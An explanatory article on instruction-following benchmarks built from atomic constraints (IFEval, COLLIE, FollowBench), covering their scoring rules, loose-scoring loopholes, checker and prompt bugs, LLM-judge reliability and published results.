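# Instruction-following benchmarks built from atomic constraints: how they work and what they miss

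## What these benchmarks measure

An instruction-following benchmark is a fixed set of requests with a scoring rule. It measures how well a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) does what a user asks. Since late 2023, many such benchmarks have shared one design. The builder adds small requirements to each request, such as a word limit or a word that must appear. The builder then checks each requirement separately and reports how many the model's answers meet.

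### A request taken apart

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write an email to the landlord about repairing the boiler. The email should stay under 120 words, be polite, give two dates when the tenant is at home, and not mention money.

The *base task* is what the user wants done, apart from any requirement on how the answer must look or read. Here it is an email asking for a repair. A *constraint* is a stated requirement that the answer must meet, and the tenant has stated four. A language model can separate the two. For *ComplexIF*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one to remove every output requirement from requests in older datasets, so that they could attach new ones. They dropped the requests that contained only constraints.

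An *atomic constraint* is one that the benchmark's builder does not split further and that gets its own pass or fail. The builder decides where to stop splitting, and that choice changes the score. For example, "Two dates when I am at home" could count as one constraint, or as two if the builder separately checks that the email gives two dates and that the tenant is at home on them.

A *verifiable constraint* is one that a short deterministic program, the *checker*, can test. The checker counts words to test a word limit, and searches for a number followed by a month to test dates. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, a benchmark built entirely from verifiable constraints. A *soft constraint*, such as politeness, needs judgement. Xu and colleagues call these constraints "semantic instructions". Benchmark builders usually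 give them to an *LLM judge*, a large language model that reads the answer and decides whether it meets the constraint.

A program can't fully verify the constraint "Don't mention money". It can search for "money", "pay" and "£", but it will miss a remark about the rent unless the list also includes "rent", and it will wrongly fail an email that asks the landlord to pay attention to the pilot light. The benchmark's builder could rewrite the constraint as a ban on three particular words, but the tenant cares about the topic, so the constraint counts as soft here.

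Now suppose the model produces this email:

> Dear Mr Hale,
>
> I hope you are well. The boiler in the flat stopped working on Sunday, and we have had no heating or hot water since. Could you please arrange for someone to repair it? I will be at home all day on 14 January and 16 January, and either would suit me. If the repair has to wait any longer, I would like to discuss a reduction in the rent.
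>
> Kind regards,
> Ana

| Constraint | Kind | Basis of the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 120 words | verifiable | checker counts 75 words | pass |
| Two dates at home | verifiable | checker finds "14 January" and "16 January" | pass |
| Polite | soft | LLM judge reads the email | pass |
| No mention of money | soft | LLM judge finds the sentence about the rent | fail |

None of these four verdicts depends on whether the email is about the boiler, so a polite email offering the landlord a choice of two dates for a picnic would pass them all. Some benchmarks close this gap by also checking the base task. For example, *INFOBENCH* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) checks whether the response to a request for a questionnaire is a questionnaire.

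Benchmarks differ in how strictly they define a pass. Qin and colleagues count even a small deviation as a failure, so if a response must keep each of ten reviews to one sentence, a single longer review fails that requirement. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) assigns fractional scores and counts 0.5 or higher as a pass.

Two figures summarise the verdicts over a whole benchmark. The *constraint rate* is the share of all individual constraints that the answers meet. The *all-pass rate* is the share of prompts (a prompt is the text that the model receives) for which the answer meets every constraint. With $m$ prompts, $k_i$ constraints in prompt $i$, and $s_{ij}=1$ when the answer to prompt $i$ meets constraint $j$ and 0 otherwise:

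$$\text{constraint rate}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij}}{\sum_i k_i}\qquad\qquad \text{all-pass rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\prod_j s_{ij}$$

The landlord email alone gives a constraint rate of 75% and an all-pass rate of 0%. With a second prompt that has two constraints, both met, the rates become 83% and 50%.

Papers use different names for the share of individual constraints met and the share of requests whose constraints are all met. In that order, Zhou and colleagues report instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy, *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a soft satisfaction rate (SSR) and a hard satisfaction rate (HSR), and *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reports mCSR and sCSR. The "soft" in SSR means that an answer gets partial credit, not that the constraints are soft. The term "instruction" is more confusing, because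 Zhou and colleagues use it for a single constraint and Qin and colleagues use it for the whole request, so an "instruction-level" score can refer to either.

The tenant's constraints stand side by side, and each applies to the entire email. *Composition* is how the constraints in one request relate to each other. They can also come in sequence (describe the fault, then propose the dates), be conditional (if a plumber is coming, ask for the plumber's number) or be nested (add a postscript, and put a phone number in it). *Scope* is how much of the answer a constraint applies to, either all of it or one section. According to *IFHierBench* (2026), existing benchmarks treat constraints as one flat list and apply every check to the whole response. That is a little too broad, since Xu and colleagues point to a 2024 benchmark, ComplexBench, that arranges constraints in chains and selections.

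### Three meanings of "independent"

Small separate constraints invite the word "independent", which has three meanings here that are easy to run together.

Constraints can be separate in the sense that the request states each one on its own. In a tenant's request with four constraints, deleting "be polite" would leave the other three unchanged. Constraints stated separately may still be impossible to satisfy together. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a prompt that requires five paragraphs and fewer than 20 words. Such conflicts become more common as constraints are added. When Vasileva drew combinations from a pool of 36 constraint types, an automatic compatibility check rejected about 32% of the combinations of four and about 98% of the combinations of twelve.

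"Independent" can also mean that the benchmark checks the constraints separately, so that no verdict depends on another. Word count and politeness are independent in this sense. Qin and colleagues split a request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, followed by a two-sentence summary, into eight yes/no questions, some of which are not. Three of the questions are whether the answer includes a summary, whether the summary has two sentences, and whether it captures the overall sentiment of the reviews. An answer without a summary fails all three, so it loses three points for a single omission.

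The statistical meaning is that the constraints *fail independently*, so missing one doesn't change the chance of missing another. The chance of meeting them all is then the product of the separate chances. If the tenant's four constraints failed independently, a model that met each one 90% of the time would write a fully compliant email $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of the time. But constraints that are worded and checked separately don't necessarily fail independently. For example, a rambling email may well both break the word limit and bring up the rent.

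Vasileva measured how often pairs of constraints fail together across 15 models, using the φ coefficient, a correlation for yes/no outcomes that is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. The average was 0.067. If a model meets each of two constraints 40% of the time, it would meet both 16% of the time if they were independent, and about 17.6% of the time with a φ of 0.067. Some pairs had a much higher φ. It was 0.50 for an exact sentence count and an acrostic, which both depend on how many sentences the answer has.

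Xu and colleagues found that failures clustered more. All 14 of their models did better on three-constraint tasks than the product rule predicts, by 6 points on average, which is a large gap given an average all-pass rate of only 12.5% on those tasks. They attribute this to some tasks making every constraint harder to meet, so that failures concentrate in those tasks. Treating failures as independent therefore seems a fair approximation when the constraints are varied, but a poor one when they overlap or when tasks differ widely in difficulty.

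### From quality ratings to constraint checks

Earlier evaluations mostly measured the overall quality of answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) evaluated InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired contractors to say which answers they preferred and to rate each answer from 1 to 7. The contractors also gave each answer several yes/no labels, one of which recorded whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. Because that label covered the whole answer, the landlord email would have got a "no" that didn't show which of its four requirements it had missed.

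Human raters are slow and expensive, so Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried using OpenAI's GPT-4 instead in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They prompted GPT-4 to weigh factors such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, then either score an answer from 1 to 10 or pick the better of two. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

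That result is good for predicting preferences, but less helpful for constraints. One of the 80 test questions asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A few lines of code could check whether the rewrite complies, but the overall score blends compliance with everything else. The judges had biases too. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. They also padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of each answer's own list. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in only two cases, but two weaker judges preferred it in 21, a bias that makes them poorly suited to enforcing a 120-word limit.

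Around the end of 2023, three groups proposed checking constraints instead, for somewhat different reasons. Zhou and colleagues objected that human ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce, and that the quality of a judge's scores depends on the quality of the judge. They also thought that some requirements, such as "write with a funny tone", have no clear standard, so they left them out.

Jiang and colleagues objected that overall ratings ignore the constraints inside a request. They had three experts decide whether each of 100 answers met all its constraints. An LLM judge that checked the constraints one by one matched the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time. A judge that gave a 0–10 quality score, with anything above 5 counting as a pass, matched it 67% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the quality prompt does not ask about constraints and the cut-off at 5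 is arbitrary, but it does illustrate that rating quality is different from checking constraints. The two kinds of score can also rank models differently. The open model WizardLM-13B beat GPT-3.5 by 89.2 to 86.3 on AlpacaEval, a test of overall quality, but met only 2.2 successive added constraints on average, against 2.9 for GPT-3.5.

Qin and colleagues objected that a single score is opaque and that raters disagree about it, especially when an answer does only part of what the request asks. They had three experts rate five models' answers to 50 requests, first on a 1–5 scale and then with a yes/no question for each requirement. The researchers turned both sets of ratings into verdicts on which of two models had done better, and measured how far the experts agreed beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.284 with the 1–5 scale and 0.532 with the yes/no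 questions. The experts had already rated each answer once before they reached the yes/no questions, which may have raised their agreement slightly. Splitting a request into questions reduces the disagreement, but 0.532 is still only moderate agreement.

Benchmarks still check individual requirements in two ways. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes one line of benchmarks that uses LLM judges and another that uses programs. Developers use the scores to compare models and, as Xu and colleagues note, to reward them in training.

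### What a builder has to decide

Someone turning the tenant's email into a benchmark item must first decide whether to include only constraints a program can check, which would keep the word limit and the dates but drop politeness. They must then decide whether to add the constraints all at once or one at a time to see how many the model can handle. A builder who starts from complete written requests instead has to split each one into yes/no questions and choose a judge. The builder also has to decide how to combine the verdicts, since the email above could reasonably score either 75% or 0%. Constraints that depend on each other, or that apply to only one paragraph, complicate both checking and scoring. Once models score well, the builder has to find out whether they have learned to follow constraints in general or only these constraints in this wording. Another question is whether real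 tenants make requests like this one.

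## IFEval and constraints that a program can check

IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2023, contains only constraints that a program can check, so anyone can score a model on it without human raters or an LLM judge. This is partly why laboratories routinely include it in the scores they publish with new models.

### Building the prompts

IFEval has 25 types of constraint. Zhou and colleagues picked them for being easy to verify or common in real applications. Each type is a template with blanks, so "at most N words" becomes a constraint once the builder fills in a number. The types fall into nine groups:

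| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Don't use the words "rent" or "pay" |
| Language | 1 | Write the entire response in Korean |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript that starts with "P.S." |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly four bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word, then answer it |
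| Letter case | 3 | Use only lowercase letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Put the whole response in double quotation marks |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with building prompts by simply listing constraints after a base task such as "write an essay". Randomly chosen constraints may contradict each other, and if every prompt words a constraint identically, a model may do well only because it can handle that wording.

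The IFEval researchers first appended one to three randomly selected constraints to each base task. They then used few-shot prompting, in which a language model gets a few worked examples, to find illogical prompts, which they removed. They reworded each remaining prompt with a similar procedure. Finally, they read and edited the prompts by hand, one at a time.

IFEval has 541 prompts. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), which uses IFEval to test a training method, reports that they contain 834 constraints. That is about 1.5 per prompt, so at least 248 prompts must have only one. IFEval therefore mostly tests whether a model can follow one or two constraints at a time.

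### Strict and loose scoring

Strict scoring runs the checker on the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which can fail answers that a human reader would accept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts "I do like the cake" in bold, it types two asterisks on each side of the sentence. A simple checker then fails the email because its ending doesn't exactly match the required text.

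Loose scoring is meant to fix this. It uses three clean-ups:

- delete the asterisks that mark bold or italic text;
- delete the first line, in case it is an opening like "Sure, here it is:";
- delete the last line, in case it is a closing like "Hope it helps."

A program can apply none of them, any one, any two, or all three, which gives $1+3+3+1=8$ versions of the answer. The constraint passes if at least one version passes. If $r$ is the answer, $c$ the constraint, $T_t(r)$ the $t$-th version of the answer, and strict scoring gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, then

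$$\text{loose}(r,c)=\max_{1\le t\le 8}\ \text{strict}(T_t(r),c).$$

For the email with the bold postscript, two of the eight versions pass: the one with only the asterisks removed, and the one with both the asterisks and the first line removed. The other six either still have the asterisks or are missing the postscript. Loose scoring requires only one version to pass, so it corrects the mistake.

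But loose scoring can also pass responses that break a constraint. Suppose the tenant's email has to stay under 120 words and the model writes 121. Strict scoring correctly fails it. Loose scoring deletes the first line, "Dear Mr Hale,", counts 118 words and passes it. A response can exceed the limit by much more and still pass, because the program treats a paragraph without line breaks as one line. An answer made of three 50-word paragraphs has 150 words, but deleting the first paragraph leaves 100, so it passes too.

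The same thing can happen with any constraint that sets a maximum or bans something. Deleting the first line also deletes any comma or forbidden word in it. Constraints that set a minimum are safer because deleting text rarely helps a response meet them. Zhou and colleagues knew about the problem and recommended loose scores only as a complement to strict ones.

IFEval has four headline figures because strict and loose scoring each produce an all-pass rate and a constraint rate. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023, it met every constraint on 76.89% of prompts and met 83.57% of the individual constraints under strict scoring. Under loose scoring, the figures were 79.30% and 85.37%. Loose scoring added 13 prompts to the 416 that GPT-4 had passed under strict scoring, and 15 constraints to the 697 it had met. It isn't clear from the totals how many of these additions were bold postscripts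 and how many were over-long answers.

### Scores near the ceiling

By 2026, most large models scored far higher than that. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, reports all four figures for four of them (in %):

| Model | All-pass rate, strict | All-pass rate, loose | Constraint rate, strict | Constraint rate, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 93.2 |
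| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 86.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 83.4 | 87.0 | 88.5 | 90.0 |

GPT-4.1's IFEval score ranges from 87.8 to 93.2, depending on which metric is reported. The metric also affects how models rank, since GPT-4.1 scores higher than DeepSeek-v3.2 on the strict all-pass rate but lower on the loose constraint rate.

Laboratories don't all report the same IFEval score. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) uses the strict all-pass rate and calls it the standard in most earlier work. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) averages the strict all-pass rate and the strict constraint rate, which would raise GPT-4's original result from 76.9% to 80.2%.

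Other score tables don't name the metric. A table in Alibaba Cloud's announcement of its Qwen3.5 models has a row labelled just "IFEval", with 94.8 for GPT-5.2, 93.9 for Kimi K2.5, 93.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, 92.6 for the largest Qwen3.5 model in the table and 90.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Small models do about as well. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 95.0 for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size), again without a metric. Another Qwen table with the same bare label gives 89.8 for a model with 4 billion. LLM Reference, a website that collects published scores, records 96.66 from Liquid AI's own report in November 2026 on LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters.

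*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 met every constraint in 95.9% of a corrected set of IFEval prompts under strict scoring, failing 22 of 541. A one-point difference between two models is about five prompts, which is too few to rank strong models by.

A model with 1.7 billion parameters is unlikely to follow instructions better than GPT-5.2, even if its score is higher. The two scores come from different laboratories and perhaps different metrics, but training probably also helps explain the difference. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) points out that developers train many models on examples that resemble the test. It cites a public dataset from the Tulu 3 project whose prompts have the same structure as IFEval's. Some laboratories have begun to report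 other tests. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a table of instruction-following results includes IFBench, which uses constraint types that IFEval lacks, but not IFEval itself.

The remaining failures are spread unevenly over the 25 types. When Dong and colleagues broke down the results of six strong models by type, average accuracy was 99.1% for adding a title, but 79.7% for writing entirely in capitals and 74.2% for using a letter a given number of times. Models can also differ widely on a single type. On letter counts, GPT-5 got 97.0% and GPT-4.1 got 70.3%. Language models process text in tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, and Dong and colleagues suspect that models don't learn well which tokens contain lowercase letters. These breakdowns are the first place to look for what separates two models with similar totals.

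### What program checks gain and give up

Checking constraints by program has two clear advantages. It takes almost no compute, and it gives the same verdict on the same answer every time. LLM judges are less stable. When Xu and colleagues scored the same responses with three LLM judges, a model's score changed by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge.

Judges can also be tricked. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a "null model", which returned the same irrelevant text for every prompt, achieved top scores on three benchmarks that rely on judges. Partly for this reason, the 2026 paper uses IFEval to evaluate its own models.

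Even when the checker's verdicts are repeatable, a model's score can change between runs because its answers vary. The public leaderboard settings that *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* follows use a temperature of 0, which makes the model pick the most likely token at every step, and cap answers at 1,280 tokens. *Occamy-1.0* was tested at a temperature of 1.0, which allows random variation, with a cap of 32,768 tokens. The cap matters most for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers also have to keep that reasoning away from the checker, because a comma in it would otherwise break a ban on commas. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) deleted the reasoning and checked only the final answer.

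Dong and colleagues measured the effect of chance by giving models each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Llama-3.3-70B had a strict all-pass rate of 92.1% in a single run at temperature 0, but with the same checker, it passed all ten times on only 85.6% of the prompts.

IFEval's bigger weakness is that it leaves out everything a program can't check, including whether the model did the base task. In one prompt, the model has to say who built the first artificial ice rink, include the name, location and year, and stay within a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so "I don't know" would pass, and so would an answer with the wrong name.

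Zhou and Shbita, who work at IBM Research, tested a baseline that ignored the prompt and always gave the same meaningless output, such as "AAA". It scored 17.55 on IFEval. GPT-2, a 2019 model that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions, has a score of 19.72 on a public leaderboard.

"AAA" earns points by meeting many of the constraints that forbid or limit something, since it has no commas, avoids most forbidden words, and stays below any word limit. Zhou and Shbita report that it did well mainly on formatting constraints, such as length and letter frequency, and not on those that depend on content. GPT-2's score is therefore little evidence that it can follow instructions.

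"AAA" is an extreme case because real models try to answer the prompt. *DIAL* (2026), a paper about steering models with a small add-on network, has a more realistic baseline. The researchers deleted the constraints from IFEval's prompts, and five models still met every deleted constraint on about 10% of the prompts by accident. For instance, a model that writes long essays anyway will meet a 400-word minimum. Those ten points matter little for a model that scores 95%, but they are a third of the score for a model at 30%.

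Dong and colleagues accept that neither IFEval nor their own extension of it assesses the base task. They defend this by arguing that a response must meet the constraints to follow the whole prompt. A failed constraint therefore does show that the model didn't do what the user asked. A pass doesn't show that it did, although people draw that conclusion from the scores too, because a response can meet every constraint and still be about a picnic instead of an ice rink. Strong models seldom answer with nonsense in practice, so this gap probably matters less for comparing them than for training, where a reward based only on the checks gives a model no credit for writing about the right subject.

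### Faulty prompts and faulty checkers

Program checks are also unreliable when the program or the prompt contains a mistake. IFEval was released with mistakes in both, despite the hand editing. Dong and colleagues collected them from their own review and from users' reports, and their list of corrections covers 49 of the 541 prompts, or about 9%.

Most of these mismatches between prompt and checker are minor. In 29 cases the prompt specifies all capitals or all lowercase, and the checker also requires English, which the prompt doesn't mention. Another prompt specifies "at least 5 sections", but the checker requires exactly five. One checker could count only the letters a to z, although a prompt required the "#" character at least four times.

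Eleven of the prompts are worse. Five contradict their own checkers. One of these requires the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker passes the answer only if "o" appears fewer than six times. The other six have constraints that can't be met together, because the model must repeat a request that contains commas word for word without using any commas.

A model that followed the original prompts exactly would fail all eleven under strict scoring, so the practical ceiling for the strict all-pass rate is about 98%. A higher score on the uncorrected prompts would be suspicious, because the model would have to pass some of the eleven by disobeying them.

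Loose scoring can pass even the impossible prompts. It checks each constraint against all eight versions of the response, so different versions can satisfy different constraints. Suppose the model repeats a request that contains commas on the first line, then writes an answer without commas. The complete response meets the constraint to repeat the request, and the version without its first line meets the ban on commas. The prompt counts as passed, although no single version meets both constraints.

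Later benchmarks have had checker bugs too. For *CCTU* (2026), a test of how models use software tools under constraints, a language model wrote the checkers and people reviewed them. One checker was meant to test whether an answer used Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It required a heading, a list and emphasised text, until the reviewers relaxed it to accept any one of the three. Another was meant to test for JSON, a format for structured data, but it also counted words, so an over-long answer in valid JSON would have failed the JSON constraint as well as the length constraint.

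Reading the code will catch bugs like these. Others show up only on real answers, so it helps to compare the program's verdicts with human ones. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) compared its checkers' verdicts with labels assigned by hand without reference to them. This revealed a checker that mistook the line opening a block of code for a short title. After the fix, 18 of the 19 audited checkers matched the human labels exactly. The other, which looks for at least two named sources, wrongly failed three of fifteen answers.

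That audit is a good model for other builders, but it was small, with 15 to 31 answers per checker. A checker that makes no mistakes on 15 answers could still have an error rate as high as 18% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). According to the paper, a full audit would need 100 labels for each constraint.

To screen out contradictory prompts, Xu and colleagues let a strong model try each task up to eight times and kept the task only if at least one answer met every constraint. Such an answer proves that the task is possible, at least according to the checkers. The filter also removes tasks that are possible but too hard for that model, which makes the benchmark a little easier.

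### Constraints from a grammar

A few months before IFEval, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *COLLIE*, had already found a way to generate constraints that are certain to have a solution. They wrote a small grammar with two basic kinds of constraint. A count constraint fixes how many characters, words, sentences or paragraphs a piece of text has, or how often a given word appears in it. A position constraint fixes what stands at a given place, such as the last word of the second sentence. The builder joins these with "and" or "or". For example, a ten-word sentence whose third word is "soft" becomes

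$$\text{count}(\xi,\text{word},\text{sentence})=10\ \wedge\ \text{pos}(\xi,\text{word},3)=\text{“soft”},$$

where $\xi$ is the model's text and $\wedge$ means "and". The builder specifies only the structure. A program then searches Wikipedia, news articles and old books for text that fits it, takes the numbers and words from there, and turns the formula into an English request. Since the values come from an existing text, at least one natural answer exists.

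Yao and colleagues used 13 such structures to make 2,080 test items. GPT-4 met the constraints on 50.9% of them on average, well below the score it would get on IFEval that November. Position made a big difference. GPT-4 always started a sentence with a given word when asked, but ended one with a given word only 40% to 60% of the time. The grammar makes it easy to produce harder items by adding conditions or nesting positions. However, the base task is usually just "generate a sentence" or "generate a paragraph". A program can therefore check nearly everything an item requires, but the items have little in common with a request like the tenant's, where the constraints matter because somebody needs the email.

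## FollowBench and datasets that add constraints step by step

IFEval and COLLIE can't test whether an email is polite, because no program can check politeness. FollowBench, which Jiang and colleagues released in October 2023, covers soft constraints as well as verifiable ones. It also tests how many constraints a model can handle at once. Each request comes in five versions, called levels, and each level adds one constraint to the level below it.

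### One request at five levels

Zhou and Shbita reprint a FollowBench request about the economist Milton Friedman. Before any constraint is in place, it asks what he believed to be the sole responsibility of business. The five levels build on that question:

| Level | New constraint | How the request now describes the main topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consider what Friedman's view implies for ethics in society | "sole responsibility of business" |
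| 2 | Name one possible consequence for community relations | "single duty of business" |
| 3 | Include one relevant case study | "primary responsibility of business" |
| 4 | Give the implications of the case study | "main duty of a business" |
| 5 | Cite one expert opinion or statistic | "role of a business in society" |

At level 5, an answer has to meet all five constraints. The model gets each level as a separate prompt and writes a new answer each time, without seeing the lower levels.

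The last column shows that the main question drifted because GPT-4 rewrote the whole request every time it added a constraint. Friedman's "sole responsibility of business" has a famous short answer, to increase profits, whereas the "role of a business in society" is a much broader topic. A worse result at level 5 could therefore come from the extra constraint or from the changed question. The constraints also overlap, since an answer without a case study breaks both the third and the fourth.

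### Six ways of adding a constraint

FollowBench has 820 prompts, which are 164 requests at five levels each. They cover five categories of constraint and a mixed category:

| Category | Requests | What a new level adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 25 | A condition on what the answer covers | Five films, then five Chinese films, then five Chinese films from before 1990 |
| Situation | 22 | A fact about the circumstances | The user works from home, then also has a small child there |
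| Style | 30 | A manner of writing | Shakespeare's style, then a touch of humour |
| Format | 30 | A rule about layout, length or language | A table, then at most 20 words per explanation |
| Example | 40 | A misleading worked example | See below |
| Mixed | 17 | A constraint from any of several categories | A number of sentences, then a required keyword |

For open-ended questions about content, style and format, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write the new constraints. The prompt limited each addition to 10 to 20 words and suggested types of constraint, such as narrowing the topic, imitating an author or answering in JSON. People then selected or corrected the results. Two annotators checked that each constraint was valid and in the right category, and a third settled disagreements.

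Other content requests come from existing datasets, and each level narrows what counts as a correct answer. One prompt describes three kinds of dog and asks for three more domestic animals. By level 5, the animals must be hairy, four-legged, able to swim and lighter than 100 kg, and they can't be dogs.

Situation constraints fit the definition of a constraint less well. "I have a small child at home" is a fact, so a judge has to decide whether the advice takes it into account well enough. Half of the situation requests are reasoning problems, such as math word problems, puzzles about the order of objects, and programming tasks. In these, each new level makes the problem harder, for example by adding an object to the puzzle. A model that gets the order wrong may have understood every instruction but reasoned badly.

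Higher levels of FollowBench's "example constraints" add distractions rather than constraints. Each prompt contains five worked examples of a language task, followed by a question for the model to answer in the same way. At level 1, all five examples use the same question wording and the same answer format, such as putting the answer after "ANSWER:" or inside JSON. At level 3, the examples use three different wordings, each with its own format, and the model has to copy the format that goes with the final question's wording. A level-5 prompt therefore still has only one requirement, and the answer gets one verdict rather than five.

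The example category has a large effect on the totals because FollowBench gives all six categories equal weight. LLaMA2-Chat-70B, an open model from Meta, had an all-pass rate of 0.5% on the example prompts and 47.5% overall. Vicuna-13B, a much smaller model, had 31.0% and 51.1%. Without the example category, their averages would be 56.9% and 55.1%, putting LLaMA2-Chat-70B ahead. It therefore helps to check this category separately when citing a FollowBench total.

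### A judge that sees how the request grew

Programs check the answers to closed questions, such as extracting a name from a document. Nearly half of the prompts are open-ended, and for these Jiang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. The constraints in such a prompt run together in ordinary sentences, so the judge has to work out what they are before it can check them. Its instructions make this easier:

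1. The judge receives the original request and every later version up to the level in question.
2. It receives the tested model's answer to the last version.
3. It identifies the constraint that each level added.
4. It decides whether the answer meets each one, and ends with a list of YES and NO verdicts.

In the Friedman request, for instance, a comparison of levels 2 and 3 reveals that the new constraint is the case study.

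In the comparison with three experts described earlier, this judge matched their majority verdict on 88 of the 100 answers. Agreement fell to 79% when the researchers left the earlier versions of the request out of the prompt, compared with 67% for a judge that rated general quality. Asking about constraints therefore accounted for 12 points of the 21-point improvement over quality ratings, and including the history of the request added the other nine.

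The experts agreed with each other 85% of the time, slightly less often than the judge agreed with their majority. A majority vote filters out individual mistakes, which makes it easier to match than one person's verdict, so this difference doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert. With only 100 answers, the judge's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%.

The test compared verdicts on whole answers. If the experts failed an answer because it lacked a case study and the judge failed it because it lacked a statistic, they still counted as agreeing. The 88% agreement therefore supports FollowBench's all-pass rates more than its verdicts on single constraints.

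Some of those single verdicts are debatable. When WizardLM-13B answered the request about domestic animals with a cat, a rabbit and a hamster, the judge failed it on swimming because hamsters "are not natural swimmers", although the constraint only required animals that *can* swim. The judge accepted the cat and the rabbit, noting that the answer described them as able to swim. GPT-4's own answer, with two breeds of cat and an American mink, passed all five constraints. The same version of GPT-4 was both the judge and the highest-scoring model in the study, so its lead may be partly due to bias towards its own answers.

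### From verdicts to levels passed

FollowBench reports three scores. Two of them are calculated separately for each level: the hard satisfaction rate (HSR), which is the all-pass rate, and the soft satisfaction rate (SSR), which is the constraint rate.

The remaining score, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), counts how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from level 1. Let $S_i^n$ be 1 if the model meets every constraint of request $i$ at level $n$, and 0 if it misses any. For $g$ requests,

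$$\text{CSL}=\frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\ \max_{1\le l\le 5}\Big(l\times\prod_{n=1}^{l}S_i^n\Big).$$

The product stays at 1 until the first failure and is 0 from then on, so the maximum is the last level before that failure. (The paper writes "arg max" instead of "max". The result is the same unless the model fails level 1, when the "arg max" is ambiguous and the score should be 0.)

Here are made-up results for one model on two requests:

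| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request A, constraints met | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Request B, constraints met | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| HSR | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SSR | 100% | 100% | 83% | 88% | 80% |

On request A, the model passes levels 1, 2, 4 and 5. The values inside the maximum are 1, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so its CSL is 2. On request B, it passes only the first three levels, but its CSL is 3. Request B therefore gets the higher CSL, although the model passes more levels on request A. The model's average CSL over the two requests is 2.5.

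That would be reasonable if a model that failed with three constraints also failed with four. Jiang and colleagues checked this by measuring failure consistency, which is how often a failure at one level persists at higher levels. It was 42.2% for GPT-4 and 64.0% for ChatGLM3-6B, the weakest model in the study. GPT-4 often passed a higher level after failing a lower one, as in request A.

The researchers suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to the number of constraints. Part of the gap follows from failure rates alone, since a model that fails less often is also less likely to fail again. Some apparent recoveries may also come from rewording between levels or a mistake by the judge. A single failure is weak evidence of a strong model's limit, so CSL shouldn't be read as the maximum number of constraints the model can follow.

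### Results from 2023 to 2025

Jiang and colleagues tested 13 models in 2023. These are the HSRs for five of them, in per cent, with their CSL:

| Model | CSL | Average | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.3 | 73.4 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 73.9 | 61.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.9 | 66.2 | 80.3 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 61.1 | 53.2 |
| Qwen-Chat-72B | 2.4 | 55.3 | 73.8 | 63.3 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 39.9 |
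| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 2.1 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 53.3 | 46.0 | 40.2 | 37.9 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 1.6 | 38.7 | 60.9 | 46.6 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 21.4 |

All five models did much worse at level 5 than at level 1, but the decline was not always steady. In the mixed category, GPT-4's score rose from 40.0% with three constraints (level 3) to 66.7% with four, then fell back to 40.0% with five.

Jumps like this can easily occur with so few requests. GPT-4's scores in the mixed category are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the rise probably represents four more passes. Most other models' scores in that category are multiples of one seventeenth, which suggests the models didn't all answer exactly the same set of requests.

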